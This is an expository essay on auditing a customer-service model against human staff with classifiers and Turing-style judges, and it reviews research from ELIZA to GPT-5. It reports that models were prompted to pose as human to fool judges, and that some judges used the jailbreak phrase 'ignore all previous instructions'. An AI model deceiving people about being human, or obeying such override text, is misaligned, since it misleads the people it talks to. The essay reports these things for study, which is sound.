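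HUSE is still only a lower bound on the distance. It also requires the model's probabilities, which a commercial provider may not give the shop. Crowdworkers probably can't judge how typical a whole chat is as well as they can judge a sentence.

### Is the accuracy better than guessing?

A discriminator that has learned nothing will sometimes score above 50% by luck. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) turns the comparison with 50% into a significance test. The auditor trains a classifier on part of the labelled transcripts and tests it on the rest, as in the shop's audit, then calculates how likely an accuracy at least this high would be if the two sources were identical.

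If the two sources were identical, the discriminator's answers would be coin tosses, and its accuracy on n test transcripts would average ½ with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ (2√n). For the shop's 800 held-out chats, the standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points, so any accuracy above roughly 52.9% is significant at the 5% level. The shop's 80% is far above that threshold, whereas an accuracy of 51% or higher would occur by luck about three times in ten.

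Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on conference papers, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. The test detected the difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on neuroscience in every trial. When both samples consisted of Bayesian papers, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

They also give a formula for the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, then at the 5% level

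power ≈ Φ[(ε√n − 0.82) ÷ √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 800 chats, the power reaches 80% once the true accuracy is about 54.4%. A non-significant result therefore makes it unlikely that this discriminator is much better than that, but leaves open what a better one would find.

The shop doesn't learn much from a significant result either. The staff and the model are bound to differ in some way, so with enough chats the test will almost always detect a difference. The accuracy is more informative because it gives a minimum size for the difference.

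### A common habit and a rare act

Suppose the model uses a bulleted list in 60% of its answers and the staff do so in 5%. A discriminator that labels an answer "model" whenever it contains a list, and "staff" otherwise, correctly labels 60% of the model's answers and 95% of the staff's. It reaches a balanced accuracy of 77.5% using only a difference in layout that most customers would hardly notice.

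Suppose the model does something seriously harmful in 1 in 10,000 transcripts, such as reading out another customer's address. The staff never do this, and nothing else differs. The best discriminator answers "model" for the transcripts with the harmful act and "staff" for all the others. It correctly labels 100% of the staff transcripts and 0.01% of the model's, so its balanced accuracy is 50.005%.

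This is hard to tell from guessing. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, with ε = 0.00005, the accuracy test needs about 270 million held-out transcripts for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and about 620 million for an 80% chance. Half of those 620 million come from the model, and that half contains the harmful act about 31,000 times. An auditor who already knows what to look for needs only about 30,000 model transcripts for a 95% chance of finding the act at least once, since the chance of at least one occurrence in n transcripts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

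Most of this gap comes from the choice of statistic. The accuracy test includes the discriminator's guesses on ordinary transcripts, which are right only half the time, and the noise from hundreds of millions of these guesses hides the few transcripts that carry information. The auditor can instead flag only the transcripts to which the discriminator assigns a probability near 1 of coming from the model, and count how many of the flags are correct. If staff and model committed the act equally often, each flagged transcript would be equally likely to come from either. Five flagged transcripts would then all come from the model with probability 1/32, or about 3%, so five correct flags out of five are significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of at least five flags, the auditor needs about 67,000 transcripts from each source, or 134,000 in total.

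*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a more general version of the same idea, a statistic that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of whether its answers are right. In the example, the best discriminator outputs 0 for a transcript with the harmful act and 0.500025 for any other. A statistic built on these outputs gives nearly all the weight to the few transcripts with the harmful act.

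But all of this assumes that the discriminator has already learned to recognise the act. The shop trains its discriminator on 1,600 model chats, and the chance that at least one contains the act is about 15%. If one does, that single example isn't enough to distinguish the address from everything else peculiar to that chat. Training on 200,000 model chats would supply about 20 examples. As with the robots' rarer situations, learning the act would also improve accuracy very little, by at most 0.005 percentage points. A person who suspects the problem can search the transcripts for addresses instead.

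### Single transcripts and pairs

A discriminator's pairwise accuracy is often higher than its balanced accuracy on the same transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, the commercial detector GPTZero labelled 77.38% of single conversations correctly. The researchers also tested it on 557 pairs, each containing one conversation with a human witness and one with a machine. They took the conversation with the higher "human" score as the human's, which was correct for 89.41% of the pairs.

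A detector can be more accurate when it picks the human conversation from a pair, one human and one machine, than when it labels single conversations, partly because a pair needs no cut-off. For example, a detector might give every human conversation a "human" score of 0.9 and every machine conversation 0.8. If it labels anything above 0.5 as human, it gets 50% on single conversations, but it gets every pair right by choosing the higher score. A pair also provides two pieces of evidence. If the human conversation is ambiguous, the machine conversation may still be recognizable.

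For independently drawn pairs, this pairwise accuracy equals the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure that most research on detecting AI text reports. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, quote its upper limit:

pairwise accuracy ≤ ½ + TV − ½TV²

GPTZero's two scores give similar lower bounds on TV under this formula. Its 77.38% on single conversations implies a TV of at least 0.55, and its 89.41% on pairs implies at least 0.54. The second figure is approximate because the two witnesses in each pair talked to the same interrogator, so the pairs are not quite independent. An auditor who mistook 89.41% for a balanced accuracy would conclude that TV was at least 0.79.

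Judging pairs instead of single answers improves accuracy only when the evidence is graded. In the example with bulleted lists, a judge who looks only for lists, and guesses when both answers or neither has one, is right in 77.5% of pairs, the same as for single answers.

### Judging several transcripts together

Accuracy rises much further when the discriminator judges a whole batch from one source. If the transcripts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the discriminator can add up the logarithms of p(x) ÷ q(x) and answer "staff" if the total is positive. A batch of ten answers contains an average of six bulleted lists if it comes from the model and 0.5 if it comes from the staff. A discriminator that answers "model" when a batch has three or more lists, and "staff" otherwise, is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for single answers.

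Chakraborty and colleagues used this to answer Sadasivan and colleagues, who had argued that detection becomes impossible as TV approaches zero. With a TV of 0.1, even the best detector has an AUROC of only about 0.6 on single texts. But for any TV above zero, the distance between batches approaches 1 as the batches grow. According to their theorem, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², and is larger if the texts depend on one another, for instance by sharing a topic.

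That rate is a worst case. For the rare harmful act, the distance between batches of n transcripts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 0.95 at about 30,000 transcripts. The discriminator that scored 50.005% on single transcripts would score 97.5% on batches of that size, again provided it could recognise the act.

In an experiment with news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs, Chakraborty and colleagues raised the AUROC of a simple word-based classifier from 73% to 97% by giving it two texts instead of one. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent text should raise 73% to only about 81%. The researchers also rebuilt the training set from pairs of texts, which may account for some of the improvement.

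Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, found a smaller gain on a harder task. They tried to tell whether a person or a language model had graded a set of answers, using the answers and their scores but no written comments. They added up the evidence over each group of grades, as in the formula above. On one dataset, the F1 score (which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of targets found) rose from 63.9% with one grade to 85.0% with sixteen. On another dataset, F1 fell from 99.8% to 66.9% when the grades came from a mixture of models.

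Batch accuracy is a poor measure of how much the shop's model differs from the staff, because any difference will push it towards 100% if the batches are large enough. Transcript length has a similar effect. A whole chat contains at least as much evidence as any one of its replies, so accuracy on chats is not comparable with accuracy on single replies.

### What do detectors with error guarantees promise?

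Some recent detectors come with a limit on one kind of error. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, compare the score of a new text with the scores of m texts that people are known to have written:

p-value = (1 + number of human texts with a higher score) ÷ (1 + m)

The detector flags the text as machine-written if this value is at or below a chosen level, such as 1%. As m grows, the share of human texts it wrongly flags settles at or below that level, if new human texts resemble the m texts used for comparison.

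The guarantee doesn't limit how many machine texts the detector misses. At the 1% level, the detector caught between 83% and 99% of machine texts in the eight domains it had trained on, such as news and medicine. At the same level on an outside benchmark of 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human texts but caught only 45% of the machine texts, compared with 78% at the 5% level.

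Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that people often misunderstand such figures and should not treat a detector's result as decisive. One of their reasons is that "LLM-generated text" has no clear definition once people edit what a model writes. Unless the staff themselves used a language model, an audit mostly avoids this problem because the auditor knows where each transcript came from.

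The shop could use the method to decide which chats to flag, by setting the threshold so that the discriminator flags 1% of held-out staff chats and then counting the flags among the model's chats. If the discriminator flagged 45% of the model's chats, TV would be at least 0.44. For an act that occurs once in 10,000 chats, a 1% threshold is far too loose, because it would produce about 100 false flags for every real one. The threshold would have to flag at most 1 in 10,000 staff chats. With m staff chats for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (1 + m), so the shop would need at least 9,999 staff chats for the comparison alone, but it has only 2,000.

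## How were human judges fooled before language models?

Human judges, like classifiers that score 50%, can miss real differences. The programs that fooled people between the 1960s and 2014 mostly matched key words and chose among stock replies, so they differed from people in many ways. The judges missed these differences partly because of their own habits and partly because of the rules they worked under.

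### A simulated therapist and a simulated patient

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. It was the first chatbot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, key words in the user's sentence trigger rules that take the sentence apart, and other rules build a reply from the pieces. A rule for "my", for example, could turn "My brother never calls me" into "Why do you say your brother never calls you?" In its best-known version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist, who can plausibly answer a statement with a question without knowing anything about the subject.

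Nobody asked ELIZA's first users to judge whether they were talking to a person, and they had no time limit. In a well-known story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged when he mentioned that he could read the logs of all the conversations. She presumably knew that ELIZA was a program, so the story is better evidence of attachment than of deception. But it does show how much meaning people will read into a reply that contains almost none. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) compares this habit to seeing ships in clouds.

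PARRY, a program from Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford University, simulated a paranoid patient. According to *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), it checked each sentence for signs that the interviewer meant harm. An insult raised a variable for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and either raised one for mistrust. PARRY then chose a reply from prewritten lists, based on these levels and the topic. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, stayed on the topic or started a new one.

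Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, a typewriter that sends text over a wire. The researchers did not tell them that one was a program, to avoid irrelevant questions. Colby and Hilf then sent 100 other psychiatrists pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and asked which was the program's. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Among 67 members of a society for computer scientists, 32 (48%) were right.

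The readers knew about the program and presumably had no time limit, but they could not question it. The interviewers did not know there was a program to detect, though they could ask anything, one sentence at a time. Colby and Hilf admit that ideal judges would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their 1971 model would fail such a test. The samples were also small, and with 41 psychiatrists the margin of error runs from about 36% to 66%.

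Colby later reported a stricter test, in which ten psychiatrists interviewed both a patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes each and judged after every exchange whether they were talking to a person. Five of the ten identified the program, the number expected from guessing, but with only ten judges the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

PARRY played a paranoid patient, so its failures looked like symptoms. In a sample interview, the psychiatrist asked why people stared at the patient, and PARRY replied "What about my looks?" That answer would seem odd from a shop assistant, but a paranoid patient might well give it. Weizenbaum parodied PARRY by announcing a model of infantile autism that ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. It never responded, which he said was exactly how a patient would behave.

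PARRY chose its replies from fixed lists and started every interview in the same state, so the same sentences should recur across interviews. A discriminator trained on a few hundred interviews would probably have detected the repetition.

### The Loebner Prize

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual award for the program that judges found most human. The organisers thought that no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so they limited each witness to one topic and required the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". They recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special expertise in computer science.

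The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human and at least two were programs. They ranked all the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people. Faulty equipment reduced the number of human witnesses from four to two, and the time with each witness fell from about 15 minutes to about seven.

Ten judges each gave a verdict on six programs, and eight of the 60 verdicts were "human". Five of the eight went to one program, by Joseph Weintraub, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped, much as ELIZA had, but did so badly. When a judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", its reply ended with "aren't i?"

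Shieber, a referee at the contest, calls the choice of whimsy as a topic "PARRY's finesse". Nonsense then counts as staying on topic, and no answer can expose the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When told that this was against the rules, he suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also prohibited.

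The referees struggled to define what counted as a trick. One proposal was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket. The second question is probably more revealing, because a programmer might well store facts about zoos but is unlikely to have anticipated a comparison with a breadbasket.

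The scoring may have added an error or two. The judges had heard that at least two humans would take part, and only two did. A judge who classed one of them as a machine therefore had to class at least one program as human.

Later contests did not limit topics, but a persona could still excuse a program's mistakes. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

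### Did Eugene Goostman pass?

In June 2014, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah staged 150 three-party tests at the Royal Society in London, with five programs and 30 judges. One program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, report that each judge questioned Eugene once, at the same time as a human witness. Judges had five minutes for both conversations, or about two and a half minutes for each. They could raise any topic, and they knew that one witness was a machine. They marked each witness as human, machine or unsure. Ten of the 30 judges did not identify Eugene as a machine.

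Warwick and Shah (2016) note in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the judges included a professor of AI and two actors. The organisers had told the judges that some of the hidden humans might be children or non-native speakers of English, so they had reason to expect a persona like Eugene's. Vladimir Veselov, one of Eugene's developers, explained that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything.

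Eugene also avoided questions and asked its own. When one judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, it refused to answer "such a provocative question" and asked about her job. The exchange turned into a small quarrel, and she classed Eugene as a human who spoke English as a second language. The transcripts in Warwick and Shah's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* show that Eugene used the same stock sentence, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from", with three different judges. Each judge met Eugene only once, so none of them could see the repetition.

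The University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the program Eugene Goostman was the first to pass the Turing test. It gave the pass mark as more than 30% of conversations and said Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Professor Murray Shanahan points out that the 30% was Turing's forecast for the year 2000. To pass, a machine had to fool the interrogator as often as a man imitating a woman would. Shanahan also objected to the five-minute limit and to the program's persona, which he thought bent the rules.

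Shanahan's reading fits Turing's paper better, and the claim is doubtful even by the university's own standard. At least one of the ten judges marked Eugene as "unsure", not as human, so at most nine of the 30 took Eugene for a person, which is no more than 30%. Warwick and Shah count any failure to identify the machine as a success for it, and by that rule the 33% figure is correct.

The sample was also too small to be conclusive. With ten of 30 judges fooled, the margin of error runs from about 19% to 51%. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the event, gives the program's earlier scores as 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. The rise from 2012 to 2014 was little more than one judge in 30.

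### Mistaking people for machines

Judges also mistake humans for machines. Shah and Henry (2005) call this the confederate effect in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, after the Loebner contests' word for the hidden humans. At the 1991 contest, three of the ten judges classed Cynthia Clay, a confederate who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a machine. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about him.

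In the 2003 contest, nine judges questioned two humans and eight programs for five minutes each. Both humans scored higher than every program, but they averaged only 3.87 and 3.67, where 4 meant "probably a human". Shah and Henry later gave 99 children and adults one transcript each, chosen from conversations that the judges had got wrong. In one transcript, 61% of readers thought the male confederate was a machine. In another, only 16% thought the same man was a machine, while 76% thought the judge was. The researchers had picked difficult transcripts, so these rates are not typical, but they show how much judgments of the same person can vary between conversations.

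The same behaviour can make a program seem human and a person seem like a machine. *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* (Shah and Warwick, 2016) describes a judge in the 2008 contest who asked a hidden international student for his favourite film. The student returned the question, and the judge classed him as a machine. Eugene did much the same in 2014, and it helped the program seem human.

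Warwick was a hidden human at Bletchley Park in 2012, and none of his six judges classed him as human. In one conversation he alluded to the British television comedy *The Good Life*, which the judge apparently did not know. Another hidden human told a judge, "I do not have a name", and the judge chose "machine". The organisers had asked the humans not to reveal their identities, which may explain the answer. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Hill found no discussion of what instructions hidden humans should receive, such as whether to answer personal questions or to dismiss a mathematical puzzle as silly.

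In an audit, these errors affect the reference transcripts, so an auditor needs the judge's verdicts on those as well as on the model's transcripts. Suppose a supervisor at the shop reads a mixture of chats, without labelled examples, and marks 40% of the model's chats and 40% of the staff chats as machine-written. The model passes as human 60% of the time, but so do the staff. The balanced accuracy is therefore 50%, and the verdicts contain no information about how the model differs from the staff.

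The shop would do more damage if it used such a judge to improve the model. A supervisor who shared the 1991 judge's view of expertise would reject well-informed answers as mechanical. The shop might then rewrite the model's instructions until its answers seemed more human to the supervisor but were less informed about deadlines than the staff's.

A discriminator trained on labelled staff chats is less likely to make this error, but it can still misjudge someone unusual. If one employee out of 50 writes long, expert answers and the model does too, the discriminator may label that employee's chats as the model's.

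### Does the test reward trickery?

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) argue that the test is a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the judge fails to detect a difference, and psychology students learn early not to design experiments that aim to find no difference, because nobody can say how hard the experimenter should have looked. A pass could mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge did not think of a revealing enough question.

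Their example comes from Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Research suggested that American women use a wider range of colour words than men. A judge who knows this can ask about shades of red and may expose a man who had fooled every earlier judge. Each discovery of this kind makes the game harder, so the game has no stable endpoint.

Hayes and Ford also object that the game calls for "an artificial con artist". To win, a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people and make its human opponent look mechanical. One winning Loebner program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed.

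Shieber makes a related argument about annual prizes. He imagines a contest for human-powered flight in 1492, which a man wins by putting springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone builds bigger springs and nobody discovers the wing. Similarly, stock replies and typing errors raise a program's score at once, whereas research on language may take decades to show results. This argument is mainly against the restricted contest, since Shieber accepts Turing's unrestricted version as a test of intelligence for the purposes of his argument.

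Defenders of the test reply that a longer test, with expert judges who may ask anything, would expose the tricks. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. The judge would ask questions that draw on associations built up over a lifetime, such as how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. Language models have since learned many such associations from human text, so his claim is less secure for them than for programs like Eugene.

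The early record gives this reply some support. Computer experts could easily pick out the programs in the 1991 contest, partly because they recognised ELIZA's techniques. Weintraub also knew two ways to expose his own program, and only the rules protected it from them. But the computer scientists who read PARRY's transcripts did no better than chance, so expertise may not help much if judges can't ask questions. More time is not always enough either, since GPT-5 still won at least half of its games when Jones and Bergen gave their judges 15 minutes.

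Warwick and Shah see no need to replace ordinary judges. Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines, and Warwick and Shah regard human fallibility as part of what the test investigates. To support short tests, they cite an experiment in which students distinguished true from false confessions better after 15-second clips than after 60-second ones. But those students were watching people on a screen, so the result is weak evidence of how long a judge needs to detect a program from text.

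Better judges make a pass more impressive, but Hayes and Ford's basic objection remains, because an even better judge might still find a difference. The same objection applies to a discriminator that scores 51% in an audit. Their complaint that the game can register only complete success applies much less to an audit. If the same discriminator's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% after a change to the model, the drop measures partial progress, at least on the features that this discriminator uses.

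### Which weaknesses could a trained classifier share?

| Weakness of human judges | Example | Could a trained classifier share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity towards odd answers | Weintraub's "whimsical" program | Mostly no. It has no habit of finding sense in nonsense, and can learn that the reference transcripts rarely contain such answers. |
| A persona that excuses failure | PARRY, Eugene Goostman | Partly. A persona helps if the reference includes similar people, but stock phrases that recur across transcripts can still give the program away. |
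| Restricted questions | The 1991 ban on "trickery or guile" | Yes. It cannot detect a difference that the requests never bring out. |
| Short time | Five minutes for Eugene and a human together | Yes, if the transcripts are short. Training on many of them helps with common differences, less with rare ones. |
| Wrong expectations of machines | Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare | Less often, because it learns from labelled examples. It can still go wrong if those examples come from an older model or leave out unusual people. |

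## What do Turing tests of language models show about human judges?

Language models rarely make the crude mistakes that could expose ELIZA or Eugene Goostman, so judges must rely on subtler cues. Experiments from the 2020s are large enough to show which cues judges use, and the most common ones often mislead them.

### Three-party games with 284 people

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. The median conversation had eight messages.

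The machines were ELIZA and three language models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B. The researchers told all three models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. In some games, the researchers also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt, which is an instruction to play a human character, in this case an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt included instructions to keep replies very short and not to pretend to know much about the world.

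A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. The five-minute columns below cover 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
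| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The last column comes from a replication with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, in which nobody could stop before 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The median conversation grew to 22 messages, but the judges still could not reliably pick out the human when the machine was GPT-5 or LLaMa. The extra time may have helped a little, since the win rates of LLaMa and ELIZA were both about ten percentage points lower than in the five-minute Prolific games, though drops of that size could be due to chance.

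### What counts as a pass?

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A pass therefore means the experiment failed to detect a difference. Hayes and Ford objected to this kind of criterion in 1995.

A Turing test with too few games can miss a real difference between a model and people. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games against Prolific judges. The judges were right in the other 44, which is not significantly better than chance, but their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The undergraduates picked the human in 47 of 65 games against the same model, so it clearly differed from people in ways a judge could notice.

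ELIZA, the positive control, had a win rate of 23%, which shows that the judges were not just guessing. But ELIZA is easy to detect, and a judge who catches it may still miss a smaller difference.

GPT-4o is a somewhat harder control because it writes fluently, but it won only 21% of its games. Neither control shows how small a difference the judges could have detected. The shop could test this in its own audit by preparing copies of its model that offer vouchers in 50%, 20% and 10% of refund chats, and seeing at which rate the judge stops detecting the difference.

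Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it did not fit their idea of an AI. One thought it was too sarcastic to be an AI, and another did not think an AI would be so rude.

### Wrong more often than chance

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 185 of 254 games. Guessing would almost never produce a result so far from half, so the judges must have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They resemble the players who picked the simulated fish all six times.

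The judges' mistakes are evidence that GPT-4.5 talked differently from the people it competed with, because someone who always reversed the judges' verdicts would have been right in 73% of these games. That pairwise accuracy requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.26 between the human and the machine conversations. The figure is approximate because the two witnesses in each game talked to the same judge.

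Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A model can fit the judges' idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who had no persona to play, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had posed as introverted 19-year-olds who use slang.

The researchers acknowledge that a win rate far above 50% could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also vary in how human they seem, so one of two real people might win most of the time too. This is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass, but in an audit any reliable difference matters, whichever way the judge interprets it. If the shop's supervisor mistakes the model's chat for the staff's in 73% of pairs, the model doesn't behave like the staff.

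### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, for example by asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% of games, asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Judges could use several of these strategies in one game.

The most accurate judges were those who said something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either. Weintraub, who wrote the "whimsical" program of 1991, had also recommended gibberish for exposing it. But Jones and Bergen point out that the judges who thought of these tactics may have been more skilful in general.

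Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can imitate experiences such as being in love fairly easily because people have written so much about them.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were more accurate when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or when they noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would rather than by showing how much they knew.

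The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific judges and were more accurate overall. However, almost every strategy worked better for the undergraduates, so their choice of questions can't be the main reason they were more accurate. They may have benefited from sharing a campus and its slang with the human witnesses.

Most customers' messages to the shop are probably as ordinary as small talk and may reveal as little. The auditor could add odd requests, but staff would then need to answer them too, because the stored chats contain few examples of staff responding to gibberish.

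### Colloquial Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people each judged one three-party game in which the witnesses were ChatGPT 5.2 and a human. In each round, the judge sent both witnesses a question, read their answers, guessed which one was human and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

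Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 (47%) were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the judges had given them the lowest confidence rating. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be well above or below half. The paper doesn't describe using a weak program like ELIZA as a control, so the final verdicts alone can't show whether the judges could detect anything.

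The 178 verdicts on single questions are more informative. The researchers grouped them by the judge's main reason and scored each group by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the group's total, so guessing gives a score of 0.

| Judge's main reason | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known or presumed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
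| Physical presence in the world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |

The overall accuracy near 50% therefore came from good and bad strategies cancelling out. In 23 verdicts, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Judges guessing at random would get two or fewer of the 17 decided verdicts right only about once in 850 tries. In one game, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended investing in Bitcoin at 18, but the judge chose the other witness as the human because that answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

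The categories are partly a matter of judgement, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 39% of the verdicts. The colloquial cases depend less on the researchers' judgement because the judges named the cue themselves.

In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to another social group, language was the most reliable cue because outsiders got the local style slightly wrong. ChatGPT wrote convincing colloquial Finnish, so judges who relied on language picked the machine as the human.

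Segersven and Henttonen also tested whether a model needs a human expert to write its persona. They described the experiment to a model and asked it for a suitable prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details and avoids lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Bergen had said that models could seem human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result suggests that a later model could work this out, at least when asked.

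### Would more time help?

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) argue that short time limits may explain why models have passed Turing tests. They put the judge and the human witness in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, let them practise with the chat program first, and set no time limit. They excluded students and staff from computer science and philosophy. Judges took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of the 37 identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine.

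The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing. The researchers follow the philosopher Jack Copeland's reading of Turing's paper, which says that a machine passes if judges do no better against it than they do in this game. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of that standard.

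However, time is unlikely to be the main explanation. In their own experiment, judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games. GPT-5 passed in 15-minute games, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed in games of half an hour or more. More plausible reasons are that GPT-4-Turbo was an older model and that its prompt asked for formal answers of up to two sentences. A student who chats formally probably seems suspicious from the start.

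At the other extreme, players of the online game "Human or Not?" (2023) had two minutes to decide whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. According to Temtsin and colleagues, about 1.5 million people took part, and they correctly identified chatbots 60% of the time. Some players deliberately imitated chatbots, so the human messages weren't a sample of ordinary conversation.

### Cues that go out of date

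A judge can fail because the texts barely differ or because the judge misses a difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They asked people and models to explain what a character in a short story was thinking or doing, kept only the correct answers, and paired each model's answer with a person's. Each of 3,824 judges saw one pair. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's.

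The researchers measured the judges' sensitivity with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges get better. When the model changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5, d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 for judges looking for the AI, and from 1.10 to 0.27 for judges looking for the human. Most of the information that separates the two sources was still in the text, but the judges made poor use of it. A simple classifier given 12 features of the text could still tell the sources apart with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% with GPT-4.

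Length had been the best cue for identifying GPT-4, which wrote longer answers than people did. GPT-5's answers were no longer distinctive in length, and differed from people's mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Judges still relied on length. Those who often used chatbots did better when looking for the AI, because they had switched to punctuation and typing errors. Frequent use made no difference for judges who were looking for the human.

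The judges were better at finding the AI than at finding the human, especially with GPT-5, even though the two tasks are logically the same when there are only two answers to choose from. If the shop uses human judges, it should probably ask them which chat is the model's.

Length may also explain why people did well in another test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told humans from AI with 72.1% accuracy, but the AI's messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. The Finnish researchers removed this cue by having ChatGPT match the length of the human's answers. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people were similarly accurate (72.8%) in spoken conversation.

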